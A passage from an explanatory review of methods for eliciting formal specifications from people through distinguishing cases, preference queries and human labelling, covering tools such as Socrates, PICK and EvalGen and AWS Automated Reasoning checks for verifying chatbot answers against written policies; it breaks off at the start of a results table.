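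If the user accepts abstract examples that together cover every possible input, the program is correct on all of them. The user has approved the general statements directly, so this guarantee doesn't rely on one label standing for a whole class of inputs. But each question is harder, because to reject an abstract example the user must supply a concrete input on which the program goes wrong. That makes the question close to an equivalence query about part of the program. With a solver standing in for the user, the method reduced the average number of concrete examples from 10.3 to 6.6 on the most demanding of the paper's three benchmarks, but the user also had to judge about three abstract examples before rejecting each wrong program. The patterns suit text better than arithmetic. For multiplying two digits, many of the "abstract" examples would be single facts such as 9 × 2 = 18.

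*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) replaces labels with multiple-choice questions. In its example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She edits one photo, but the result also fits the rule "blur everyone who isn't smiling". The next photo she had to mark up might be a crowd scene, so the paper's tool, Socrates, instead describes an imaginary photo of three people with different hair, expressions and positions, and asks which of them should stay unblurred.

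Socrates first finds conditions on the input that guarantee different results from pairs of candidate programs. An optimiser combines these conditions into one description that separates as many pairs as possible, with a penalty for length. The tool then groups the candidates by what they would do, merges the groups into at most four of similar size, and finds a short condition that identifies each group. A language model then puts the question into English.

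A question with four possible answers can cut N candidates to a quarter, so the lower limit falls from log₂ N to log₄ N questions, which is half as many. But the paper compares Socrates with methods in which the user supplies the correct output for a given input, and those answers can also separate the candidates into more than two groups. Across 157 tasks with simulated answers, Socrates needed between four and six questions on average, depending on the type of task. The older methods needed about as many, except on one type of task, where Socrates needed more.

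The clearer benefit was in the results. Socrates found the intended program in every task, while the older methods found it in 76 to 86 per cent. They stop once the remaining candidates agree on a fixed collection of inputs, and the candidates may still differ elsewhere. Informative questions also tend to be complicated. When Barnaby and colleagues turned off the optimiser, the descriptions became a third shorter but the number of questions doubled. (People also answered the multiple-choice questions more accurately than they supplied outputs.)

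### Temporal rules without equivalence queries

The most complete recent test of distinguishing cases is by Roy and Huang, whose behaviours are traces, or finite sequences of events. Their program works like this:

1. The user labels some initial traces, ten in the main experiments.
2. The program builds every formula up to a certain size from the names of events and operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". The formulas that agree with the labels form the version space.
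3. It takes one of the smallest of these as its proposal, picks a rival, and searches for a trace that one accepts and the other rejects.
4. If it finds one, the user labels the trace, and the program discards every formula that gives the wrong verdict. If the proposal is among them, the rival replaces it.
5. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the program discards the rival without asking the user anything.

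The program stops once it has ruled out every alternative to the proposed formula, so it never has to ask whether the proposal is exactly right. The paper proves that the final formula is equivalent to the intended one if the intended formula was among the candidates and the search always finds a distinguishing trace when one exists.

The proof also shows that the number of questions after the initial traces is at most one less than the number of inequivalent candidates. With millions of formulas, this bound is too loose to use as an estimate, because in practice a single label eliminates a great many formulas.

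Roy and Huang tried the program on 36 target formulas, with a simulated user who always answered correctly. For 20 of them, a trace could be any sequence over three events. The other 16 were set in simulated environments (an office, a taxi and two small mazes with a key and a door), where a trace had to be possible in the environment. Including the initial traces, the program needed an average of 16.2 labels for the unrestricted traces and 12.5 in the environments. It found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 runs.

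The environments require fewer labels partly because some differences between formulas no longer matter. In the taxi world, a passenger can't be delivered without first being picked up, so "eventually deliver" and "pick up, then eventually deliver" accept the same possible traces. Counting either as correct is reasonable, but if the environment later changes, the two formulas may accept different traces, and the program may have returned the wrong one.

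These results come from the exhaustive rule, which compares the proposal with every remaining rival. Under a quicker rule, the program checks only the top three rivals and stops if none of them leads to a question. With this rule, it succeeded in 64 to 100 of the 100 unrestricted runs and 40 to 64 of the 80 environment runs, depending on how it ranked the rivals. Ranking the most similar rivals first gave the worst result on unrestricted traces, because the top three were often the proposal written another way and the program stopped while real alternatives remained.

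The shortcut also saves very little of the user's time. On average, the exhaustive rule asked at most 2.5 more questions than the shortcut on unrestricted traces and at most 3.8 more in the environments. In the environments it also had to discard around 300 equivalent rivals per run, but the computer does this without the user. Under the exhaustive rule, the ranking changed the average number of questions by no more than 3 per cent.

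Computing time is the tighter limit. For targets of size seven (counting each operator and each event as one), the program generated up to 5.1 million formulas and took about eight seconds. When Roy and Huang raised the maximum size of the candidates from eight to nine, one run generated 31.4 million formulas, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory. With ConstructFormula, the developer's patience runs out long before computing time becomes a problem, because the candidates are all the combinations of classes.

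### Hints, and the damage a wrong one does

A label shows whether a trace is acceptable but not why. Roy and Huang therefore have the program prompt the user for hints in plain language. At the first level, the user names the kind of problem, such as something missing or happening in the wrong order. At the second, the user states a requirement, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery", which must then be translated into a formula (the experiments took this translation as given). In the robot example from the same paper, the hint about deliveries reduced the number of labels from 20 to 16.

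The program can use a hint to rank the candidates, searching first those that fit the hint. It can also use the hint to prune them, searching only those that fit as long as at least one of these agrees with the labels. Pruning with correct first-level hints reduced the average number of labels from 16.2 to 14.6 on unrestricted traces and from 12.5 to 10.5 in the environments. Ranking made almost no difference.

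Incorrect hints did no harm when used for ranking under the exhaustive rule, but they did when used for pruning. When pruning with an incorrect first-level hint, the program found the right formula in only 74 of 100 unrestricted runs and 43 of 80 environment runs. With an incorrect second-level hint, it succeeded in 58 of 100 unrestricted runs. Saving about two questions is hardly worth that risk unless the developer is very sure of the hint.

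The refund agent shows why the labels may fail to correct the mistake. Suppose the developer carelessly says that every refund needs a manager's approval. Pruning then leaves only candidates that reject all unapproved refunds. A small unapproved refund to a verified customer would expose the error, but every remaining candidate rejects it, so it is not a distinguishing case and the program never presents it for labelling. The developer would see it only if it happened to be in the initial sample.

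### When the right rule is not among the candidates

A wrong hint can eliminate the right rule, but the candidate set may also have excluded it from the start. None of the guarantees about distinguishing cases covers this exclusion. Roy and Huang prevented it in their experiments by allowing candidates one step larger than the target, which in effect gave their program the target's size to within one. They acknowledge this limitation and list removing it as future work. Barnaby and colleagues likewise put the intended program into every candidate set.

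Suppose SPEX instead looks for a plain conjunction in the refund example, where the developer has accepted a small, approved refund to a verified customer.

- SPEX changes "verified" to "unverified". The developer says no, so v stays.
- SPEX changes the amount to 400. The developer says yes, because a manager approved it, so s goes.
- SPEX removes the approval. Since it now considers the amount irrelevant, the solver may choose any amount. If the refund is small, the developer says yes and the result is r ⇒ v. If it is large, they say no and the result is r ⇒ v ∧ m.

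Both results are wrong, though the developer made no mistake. A more general version of SPEX allows "or" and would avoid these errors, but it needs more questions. It learns separate conjunctions for different groups of accepted and rejected cases until together they cover all the cases. It can still use only the predicates it has.

Language models can also generate candidates. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes Monty, a tool that turns English statements about Java methods into formal ones. A language model writes five candidates, which Monty filters by testing them against the code and having a language model compare each one's meaning with the original statement. Monty then keeps the best candidate that the code satisfies and the best one that the code violates. If both exist, it finds a case on which they differ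 and asks the user about it. In the paper's example, two formulas about inserting an element into a list differ only when the element is null, Java's marker for "no object".

With so few candidates, one question is enough, and Monty usually needed none. Across 541 tasks with the model GPT-oss and a simulated user, Monty asked a question and had a correct formula among its two finalists in only 15. It ended up with a correct formula in 13 of those. But in 64 tasks, none of the model's five candidates was correct, so no choice between them could have helped. On this evidence, the lack of a correct candidate is a more common problem than an unresolved choice between two good ones.

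### Checking the result on random cases

Finding mistakes that all the candidates share requires test cases from a source other than the candidate set. Angluin's substitute for equivalence queries, a series of random tests, provides such cases. Roy and Huang use it as an optional last step.

Let ε be the formula's error, meaning the probability that it gives the wrong verdict on a randomly drawn case. One random test fails to reveal the error with probability 1 − ε. If the tests are independent, P of them all fail to reveal it with probability

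(1 − ε)ᴾ ≤ e^(−εP)

Suppose we want this to be at most δ. Setting e^(−εP) = δ and solving for ε gives

ε = ln(1/δ) / P

A formula with an error above ln(1/δ)/P would pass all P tests with probability at most δ. For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. Sixty tests without a disagreement therefore limit the error to 5 per cent, 300 to 1 per cent, and 3,000 to 0.1 per cent.

This calculation does not depend on the number of candidates, and the right rule need not be one of them. But the labels must be correct, and the formula must be fixed before the tests begin. If a test fails and the algorithm revises the formula, the new one needs fresh tests, and somewhat more of them, because each extra attempt is another chance for a bad formula to pass by luck. One way to keep the total risk at 5 per cent is to allot half of that risk to the first formula, a quarter to the second,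 and so on. With a 5 per cent error limit, this means 74 tests for the first formula, 88 for the second and 102 for the third. Even the basic 60 tests require nearly four times as many labels as Roy and Huang's program needed to find a formula.

Roy and Huang applied the check to the formulas from their quicker, top-three rule. They knew that many of these formulas were wrong. On unrestricted traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the environments, 60 tests exposed only 3 of the 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests exposed only 21.

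The difference comes from how the random cases were generated. On unrestricted traces, every combination of the three events was equally likely at each step, so wrong formulas often met cases on which they failed. In the environments, an agent produced the test traces by taking random actions, about ten on average. Such an agent seldom fetches coffee and then reaches the office, so if the target requires that, a formula that rejects every trace will agree with the target on nearly all of them. The wrong formulas that the tests missed had an estimated error of at most 0.2 per cent, and 60 tests have at most an 11 per cent chance of exposing an error that small.

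The bound held, since these formulas were wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. But the rare traces on which they failed included the ones in which the agent did its job. The error rate depends on how the test cases are distributed, so a formula can have a low error rate and still fail on rare cases, which may be the ones a developer cares about most.

Suppose one refund conversation in a thousand involves a large unapproved refund to a verified customer. The formula r ⇒ v is wrong about exactly these cases and has a 94 per cent chance of passing 60 random tests. If the correct rule is still in the version space, a solver can produce such a refund immediately, however rare it is. But if the vocabulary lacks m, the correct rule cannot be in the version space, and the developer has to rely on the random tests.

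## Can people answer the questions reliably?

Theorem 1 assumes that the developer's wishes divide all behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable, that this division stays the same while the developer is answering, and that the developer reports it correctly every time. The last assumption alone is demanding. If each answer about the refund agent is right with probability 0.99 and mistakes are independent, all 16 answers are right with probability 0.99¹⁶, or 85 per cent. With a probability of 0.95 per answer, this falls to 44 per cent. ConstructFormula cannot detect a mistake, because every possible pattern of 16 answers matches some specification.

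### What happened when people used the tool

Attie and colleagues asked eight students and two experts in logic design to build specifications with their tool. The tasks were the array properties described earlier: whether a value occurs between two positions, what a search should return, and whether an array is sorted. The results table lists 28 finished specifications. Five were wrong, all from students, and each mishandled an edge case. Two did not confine the matching element to the given range, and two were wrong about −1, the value a search returns when it finds nothing. The fifth missed the limit on the position of the "next" element.

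The number of questions ranged from 5 to 243, and the longest series of answers took 32 minutes. (The run with 243 questions appears twice, under two different tasks and with identical timings. This is probably a copying mistake, so there may have been only 27 runs.)

The tool had no undo button, so participants who noticed a wrong answer had to abandon the attempt and start again. The table shows 15 abandoned attempts across 12 specifications, all of which ended up correct. The students finished another ten specifications on the first attempt, and half of those were wrong. This is what one would expect if people can correct the mistakes they notice but cannot find the others.

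Attie and colleagues link the mistakes to partial assignments, the shortcut in which a developer marks some of the displayed values as the reason for an answer. All five wrong runs used it, and the four runs that avoided it were all correct. But four runs are very few, and the 13 runs that used the shortcut most, at least four times each, were also all correct. The shortcut is risky for the reasons given earlier, but the table doesn't show that it caused these errors. It also didn't always save time, because some participants spent longer choosing which values to mark than they would have spent on the extra questions.

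The experiment has other limits. The authors and participants judged together whether each specification was accurate, and some participants left early. The table gives results only for whole specifications, so readers cannot work out how often individual answers were wrong.

### Why informative questions tend to be hard

Some generated questions have no clear answer, unlike the question of whether an array is sorted. In 1992, Kevin Lang and Eric Baum tried to teach a neural network to recognise handwritten digits by asking people about images that an algorithm had made up. According to *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997), a typical question showed a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, people's answers were very inconsistent, and the attempt failed.

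The way the algorithm chooses questions partly explains this. It asks about cases on which the candidates disagree, and at first these include many easy ones. As answers rule out candidates, the remaining ones agree on more cases, and the cases they still disagree on lie close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

Suppose the developer wants small refunds to go through without a manager's approval but has never settled on a limit. They accept a refund of 50 and reject one of 400. An algorithm that halves the range with each question will test 225 first, and after four answers it will have narrowed the limit to a range about 22 wide. The developer may have no reason to treat one end of that range differently from the other, in which case they have no limit within it to report.

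Some distinguishing cases are easy to label. A refund of 400 without approval separates r ⇒ v from r ⇒ v ∧ (s ∨ m), and the developer can reject it immediately. Labelling becomes difficult when a predicate depends on degree, such as how large an amount is or how much a drawing looks like a 5.

Angluin and colleagues study what happens when a person answers "I don't know" or gives a wrong answer. "I don't know" is easier to deal with. If a person can't classify a case, it arguably doesn't matter how the final rule classifies it, so one version of their theory ignores such cases when judging whether a rule is correct. For some simple kinds of rule, they give algorithms that handle "I don't know" using membership queries alone. Their algorithms for wrong answers also need correct answers to equivalence queries, which people are bad at answering. It is therefore better to let a developer say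 "I don't know" than to make them guess.

Wrong answers are fairly harmless if they are independent slips, because the algorithm can ask again. If each answer is right 90 per cent of the time, asking three times and taking the majority answer raises that to 97 per cent. But a developer who has misunderstood something will make the same mistake every time, so asking again doesn't help. The error will show only if it conflicts with answers to related questions.

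Sometimes "I don't know" is only temporary. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person sorting web pages by whether they are about basketball. The person has no difficulty until a page about basketball jerseys comes up. They put off deciding, see a few more such pages, and then settle on one rule for all of them. In the paper's model, each new page about jerseys has a probability β of prompting the decision, so the decision takes 1/β pages on average. With β = 0.2, that means an average of five questions, all but the last of which yield no label. The model also assumes that the person never reverses the decision, which later experiments with language models give reason to doubt.

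### PICK: several candidates and two votes against

The fullest test with real people comes from Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. Their tool, PICK, is for people who ask a language model to write a formula and can't easily tell whether it is right. It works like this:

1. The user describes what they want in words, and a language model writes several candidate formulas, about four by default.
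2. PICK groups candidates that mean the same thing and looks for two cases that bring out the differences between the rest.
3. The user accepts each case, rejects it, or marks it "unsure".
4. If the user accepts a case, every candidate that also accepts it gets an upvote and every candidate that rejects it gets a downvote. If the user rejects a case, every candidate that accepts it gets a downvote, and nobody gets an upvote. A candidate therefore can't win just because the user disliked all the others.
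5. Two downvotes eliminate a candidate. The process normally ends when only one candidate is left and it has enough upvotes, or when none is left.

"Unsure" has no effect on the votes, so users can skip a case and come back to it later.

Early trials led to the two-vote rule. When one downvote was enough to eliminate a candidate, a large share of participants eliminated all of them. Raising the limit to two reduced that share by 27 per cent on average. With the higher limit, a single mistake can't eliminate the right formula, but the user has to answer more questions. Some pairs of candidates differ on too few cases to reach the limit, so PICK lowers it to the number of cases available. For example, the patterns a* ("any number of a's, or none") and a+ ("at least one a") disagree only about the empty string.

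PICK also displays all earlier answers and lets the user change them. It keeps counting votes for eliminated candidates, so a corrected answer can bring one back. Participants in Attie and colleagues' experiment had to start over.

Cases appear in pairs because psychologists have found that people notice small differences more easily when they see things side by side. A language model can suggest further cases, which are sometimes easier to judge than those computed from the formulas. For example, if the question is whether the day or the month comes first in a date, 10-10-2012 may distinguish two formulas, but a person can't tell which number is the month, as they can with 22-04-2012.

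### How accurate people were with PICK

Prasad and colleagues recruited people with programming experience through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. They tested PICK on regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings, and on access-control policies, which determine who may do what with which files or machines. In each study, one group of 50 simply chose a formula from a list of candidates. The other two groups, also of 50 each, judged cases with PICK, either with the candidates visible or with the candidates hidden. The percentages of participants who ended with the right result were:

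| Task | Chose from a list | Judged cases, list visible | Judged cases, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a b in every even position | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| 24-hour times | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| Calendar dates (no candidate correct) | 26 | 70 | 66 |
| Variable names | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Accounting policy | 40 | 66 | 70 |
| Grading policy | 46 | 68 | 66 |
| Technology policy | 46 | 60 | 64 |

Both PICK groups did significantly better than the list group on the even-position words, the dates and the accounting policy. Only one of the two did on the 24-hour times and the grading policy, and neither did on the remaining tasks. Showing the candidates made no significant difference.

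The dates task shows how people can miss errors when they read formulas. The candidate chosen most often in the list group, by 19 of its 50 members, has the lengths of the months the wrong way round, so it accepts 31 April and rejects 31 January. This error is hard to see in a long line of brackets and digits, but anyone shown 04/31/2024 as a valid date can tell it is wrong. Even among the 13 members of the list group who said they regularly used regular expressions, none got both the dates and the even-position words right.

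The third study was about temporal logic, with tasks such as "the red light is on in exactly one state". The 50 participants didn't need to know the notation, because they judged sequences of coloured lights and never saw a formula. Of their results, 56 per cent were correct. In two earlier studies, people who knew temporal logic wrote formulas for the same descriptions and were right 43 and 44 per cent of the time. The comparison somewhat favours PICK, because its candidates always included a correct formula, while people in the earlier studies had to write their own. Most of the advantage also came from a single task. Still, it is impressive that people who couldn't read the notation did at least as well as people trained in it.

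The number of questions stayed manageable. Participants who reached the right formula judged a median of 8 cases when there were three candidate formulas, 16 when there were seven and 14 when there were nine.

However, between 16 and 42 per cent of the participants who judged cases in the first two studies got the wrong result, as did 44 per cent in the third. These were small textbook problems, and the participants had no stake in the answer. A developer specifying their own system would presumably take more care, but their list of candidates would be less likely to include a correct one.

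### When every candidate is eliminated

PICK can end with no candidates. The user may have misjudged some cases, the language model may have written no correct formula, or the user may not have had a consistent idea of what they wanted. Accepting the language model's first suggestion would have been a mistake in any of these situations, so Prasad and colleagues treat an empty result as a useful warning.

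The warning is possible because PICK has few candidates and uses more questions than it needs. With four candidates and ten labelled cases, most patterns of answers conflict with all four. ConstructFormula allows every combination of verdicts, so no pattern of answers can produce a conflict.

Users who eliminate every candidate can't tell from the empty result what went wrong, though. In the access-control study, each task had a correct candidate, but the PICK groups were two to four times as likely as the list group to eliminate everything. Participants who did so had made mistakes but knew they had no answer, whereas most of those who went wrong in the list group ended up with a policy that looked plausible. Prasad and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and report it only as an observation. The same tendency casts some doubt on the dates result, because eliminating everything counted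 as correct there and some participants may have been right by accident.

The user then looks through their answers and, if these seem right, rewords the description. PICK keeps the old labels and applies them to the new candidates, so none of the work is lost.

All this relies on cases that a person can understand at a glance. An access request is short even if the policy is hundreds of lines long, and a date has ten characters even if the pattern is complicated. Database queries don't have this advantage, because a person may have to add up a whole table to judge whether a query returned the right total. Prasad and colleagues left such queries out for this reason.

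### Judging cases and reading specifications

The list groups in these studies did something close to answering an equivalence query, and most of them did badly. Participants also did poorly in the capture-the-flag study by Siu and colleagues, described earlier, even though they included people familiar with formal methods. *Little Tricky Logic*, one of the two earlier temporal-logic studies, found that people made far more errors when translating English into formulas than on its other types of question. Translation in that direction matters most to someone who has to write a specification.

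A correct answer can also hide a misunderstanding. In temporal logic, "x until y" already requires y to happen at some point. Some people write "x until y, and eventually y", which means the same thing. The formula is correct, but the redundant part suggests that the writer thinks "until" can be satisfied even if y never happens, and may well get a later formula wrong as a result.

People may be able to read a whole specification if it is presented well. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) describes PolicySummarizer, which turns a cloud access policy into a short pattern showing which files the policy allows access to. The tool first computes an exact pattern from the policy, and a language model then simplifies it. If the simplified pattern differs too much from the exact one, the tool shows the user the exact one.

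Forty-one software engineers and graduate students answered questions about policies, first from the raw policy text and then with the tool. The hardest question was which files had become inaccessible after a policy was rewritten. The correct answer was "none", because the two versions allowed the same requests. Accuracy on this question was 39 per cent from the raw text and 93 per cent with the tool. When the question was which files had become accessible, accuracy rose from 44 to 95 per cent.

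Everyone saw the raw text first and then answered the same questions again, so practice must account for some of the gain. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have raised accuracy on the hardest question to about 70 per cent at most. The remaining gain is large, and it makes sense because people did badly when they had to work out how several rules combine and well when they could read the result directly.

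Equivalence queries might therefore become easier if the developer sees what a specification permits instead of its text. But the participants only had to say what a policy allowed. A developer must also compare what the specification permits with wishes they have never written down, and the study didn't test that.

### Asking which of two behaviours is better

Another remedy is to replace some yes/no questions with comparisons, as Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023) do in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*. They cite earlier research in which people made fewer mistakes when comparing two things than when labelling one. Their own experiments used simulated answers, so the results show only that the algorithm works.

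Learning about a specification from a preference requires assuming that the developer never prefers an unacceptable behaviour to an acceptable one. Suppose two verified customers each receive a refund of 400, one with a manager's approval and one without, and the developer prefers the approved refund. This rules out every specification that accepts only the unapproved refund. It leaves r ⇒ v, which accepts both; r ⇒ v ∧ s, which rejects both; and the correct rule, which accepts only the approved one.

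Comparisons reduce the number of labels needed to find where acceptable behaviour ends, but they can't locate that point on their own. If the developer has ranked 15 behaviours from worst to best, the cut-off can be in any of 16 places, and four labels are enough to find it. But the ranking can take more than 40 comparisons. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, saving each label took roughly two extra comparisons, which is worthwhile only if comparisons are much easier or more reliable than labels.

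Comparisons also reveal some mistakes. If the developer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one answer must be wrong. The algorithm can find these conflicting answers and either drop some of them or ask the developer to reconsider.

The assumption behind the method can fail when people compare behaviours on something other than the rule being tested. A developer might prefer a warm, helpful reply that grants a forbidden refund to a curt one that correctly refuses it. If the method treated this preference as evidence about the refund rule, it would eliminate the right specification. The question must therefore make clear that the comparison is about the rule, not about which reply is more pleasant.

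### When the developer's wishes change

So far, the mistakes have come from the developer misreporting a judgement or not having made one yet. People also change their minds about cases they have already judged.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this in nine people who used language models in their jobs. The paper's tool, EvalGen, helped them build automatic checks for a model's outputs. A language model suggested criteria and wrote several possible checks for each, while the user marked outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then selected the checks that agreed best with those marks.

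The participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by marking. Some of them went back and changed earlier marks. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" and concluded that nobody can fully settle the criteria before looking at outputs. If this is right, the division that Theorem 1 assumes doesn't exist when the questions begin, and answering them helps to create it.

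A much larger study has since found that people's standards also shift over months. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and choose the better one, declare a tie or say that both are bad. The study used only models that remained unchanged between May 2023 and August 2024. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17 per cent of the total over the whole period, and for the same pair of models their share rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The share also rose among voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow over time, so a change in who was voting can't be the whole explanation.

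Meanwhile, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat in 2024. People became harder to satisfy but didn't change their view of which model was better. This is good evidence for Shah and colleagues' approach, since "both are bad" resembles a yes/no label and choosing a winner is a preference. The test is imperfect because voters wrote their own prompts and so rarely judged the same answer twice, but the rise remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompts' language, difficulty and type of content.

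People sometimes revise a judgement because they have learned something. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated language models' answers over two weeks and rated them again later. Some changed a rating after trying the advice, such as a recipe, and others after checking it against another source. Their standards may have stayed the same while their knowledge of the facts changed. Similarly, a developer who sees a refund on a screen doesn't see whether the customer later turned out to be a fraudster. The test case should include any facts the verdict depends on, if they are available at the time.

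A developer can detect drift by judging some of the same cases again in each session. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used a set of control ideas in this way to estimate how much researchers' ratings of ideas had moved between two rounds. Chen and colleagues similarly used votes on other unchanged models, which reduced the average upward trend from 1.4 points a month to 0.2.

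That kind of correction is enough for a league table, where it doesn't matter which individual votes would have been different. But a specification needs the right verdict on each class, so the developer has to review the old labels if the repeated cases show that their standard has changed.

The amount of work depends on what changed. If the developer only changes their mind about large refunds with a manager's approval, ConstructFormula can reverse one label and leave the other 15 alone. But suppose they come across a refund for faulty goods and decide that such refunds should never need approval. The vocabulary has no predicate for faulty goods, and adding one doubles the number of classes from 16 to 32. Each old test case belongs to only one of the new classes, so the developer has at least 16 more questions to answer. They should also check their old answers, which they gave before realising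 that faulty goods might matter.

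## Which parts of a language model's behaviour can be specified this way now?

The refund rule depends on facts in a company's records (identity, amount, approval and payment), not on how the agent words its replies. A solver can therefore combine these facts into cases that a person can judge. Language models in commercial use already work under rules of this kind. The closest product to solver-generated cases and yes/no labels is Automated Reasoning checks, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy.

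### From a document to a set of rules

The example in AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* is parental leave, for which full-time employees are eligible after 12 months. Building the formal version takes four steps:

1. The company uploads its policy document. Language models translate it into logical rules and a list of variables, each with a type and an English description. Here the variables are isFullTime (true or false), tenureMonths (a whole number) and eligibleForParentalLeave (true or false).
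2. The service generates scenarios, which are sets of values consistent with all the rules. It shows the ones most likely to be wrong first.
3. A person gives each scenario a thumbs up if it could happen. Otherwise they give it a thumbs down and explain what is wrong.
4. The service works out rule changes from the explanations, and the person reviews and accepts them.

Suppose a scenario shows a full-time employee with 3 months' tenure as eligible. The reviewer gives it a thumbs down and explains that employees need at least 12 months, so a rule must be missing or wrong.

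*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind the service. In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues report that a 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. Going through every combination, as ConstructFormula does, is infeasible at this size. Reviewers see only a sample of scenarios, and nothing like Theorem 1 applies to the result.

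### What a thumbs up and a thumbs down mean

A thumbs up means "this could happen", whereas a yes in Attie and colleagues' method means "this is acceptable". After a thumbs up, the service saves the scenario as a test to check that the rules still allow it. If the document leaves open whether part-time employees ever qualify, a reviewer can correctly give a thumbs up to a scenario in which a part-time employee is eligible and to an otherwise identical one in which the employee isn't. The scenarios describe employees, not the chatbot. They help to settle what the policy is, and the service then checks the chatbot's claims against it. The rules don't cover other chatbot behaviour, such as being rude or telling one employee about another's leave.

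A thumbs down needs an explanation because a "no" alone doesn't determine the rule. In ConstructFormula, a "no" rejects one class from a finite list, but here tenure can be any whole number, so rejecting the employee with 3 months is compatible with a minimum of 4, 6 or 12 months. The reviewer has to explain that the minimum is 12. The service then has to translate that explanation from English into a formula, and the reviewer has to judge the result, which brings back some of the work that elicitation was meant to avoid.

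Mistakes easily get through at this stage, and there is one in AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*. To add a missing tenure requirement, the guide proposes this rule:

isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12 ⇒ eligibleForParentalLeave

The source document in the example requires "12+ months", so an employee with exactly 12 months should qualify, but the rule doesn't cover them. The rule also doesn't make anyone ineligible. The employee with 3 months doesn't meet its condition, so the rule holds whether or not they are eligible, and the scenario that the reviewer rejected is still possible. Another rule in the guide makes full-time employees with 12 months or less ineligible. This rules out the rejected scenario, but it wrongly makes the employee with exactly 12 months ineligible too. Scenarios with 3 months and 12 months would expose both problems.

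Scenarios can't reveal every problem, because each one has to be consistent with the rules. An and colleagues give an example from an airline's refund policy. One rule denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and another gives refunds to passengers whom the airline refused to board. If a passenger is refused boarding on a flight that operated, either decision about a refund breaks one of the rules, so no scenario can include that passenger. The service looks for conflicting rules separately.

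### From a customer's words to the variables

Scenarios test only the rules. A chatbot answers in English, so language models have to translate each question and answer into the policy's variables before a solver can check them. Scenarios can't expose errors in that translation, so AWS recommends a second kind of test, made up of a question, an answer and the verdict the person expects. For instance, an employee who has worked full-time for 2 years asks about parental leave, and the chatbot replies that they are eligible. The translation should set tenureMonths to 24. If it sets the variable to 2, the service will reject a correct answer even though every rule is right.

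With a correct rule for parental leave, the main verdicts work like this:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The claim follows from the rules and the stated facts | Full-time for 2 years, told they are eligible |
| INVALID | The claim contradicts them | Full-time for 3 months, told they are eligible |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false | Full-time, tenure not mentioned, told they are eligible |
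| IMPOSSIBLE | The stated facts contradict each other or the rules | Both full-time and part-time |

A VALID verdict is a proof only about the translated claim and the current rules. It doesn't guarantee that the translation is right or that the rules match what the company wants.

To catch translation errors, the service has several language models translate the same text, and a solver compares the translations. An and colleagues require all three translations to agree by default. If too few agree, the service returns the verdict TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, along with up to two competing readings and up to two scenarios that distinguish them. A common cause of disagreement is a pair of overlapping variables, such as tenureMonths and monthsOfService, which the customer can merge.

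Agreement doesn't prove that a translation is right, since all the models may make the same mistake. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett suggest translating the text into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and comparing the two formulas. This check can also miss errors. If the first translation turns 2 years into tenureMonths = 2, the English version becomes "2 months", and the second formula matches the first.

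Some text can't be translated into the policy's variables. Suppose the chatbot tells an employee that they are eligible and will receive full pay, but the policy has no variable for pay. The service can return VALID for the first claim and list the second as an untranslated claim, which it hasn't checked. An application that displayed only the verdict would make the whole answer look proven.

Even a fully translated answer can mislead. If the chatbot says that full-time employees with two years' tenure are eligible, the statement follows from the rules, but many readers will conclude that one year isn't enough. In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue that checks of logical validity can't detect such misleading answers. They suggest using language models to find them, because these models tend to draw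 the same inferences as people.

Customers used to diagnose failed tests and edit the policy by hand. In June 2026, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* announced two automatic alternatives. One searches for changes that make the policy pass the customer's tests, and the other rewrites variable descriptions and types to reduce ambiguity. Customers still approve every change, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*. The first workflow is close to learning a specification from labelled examples, with the expected verdicts as labels, but many different sets of rules can pass the same tests.

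### What the 99 per cent measures

Amazon advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). The figure above 99 per cent in the research paper by An and colleagues is for a different measure, soundness, which is 1 minus the share of all decisions in which the service wrongly approves an answer.

They tested the service on 563 pairs of questions and answers about policy documents, checking each pair three times. Of the resulting 1,689 decisions, 1,131 concerned correct answers. The other 558 concerned answers that were wrong, incomplete, contradictory or impossible to check against the document. The last two rows of the table are simple yardsticks for comparison:

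| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
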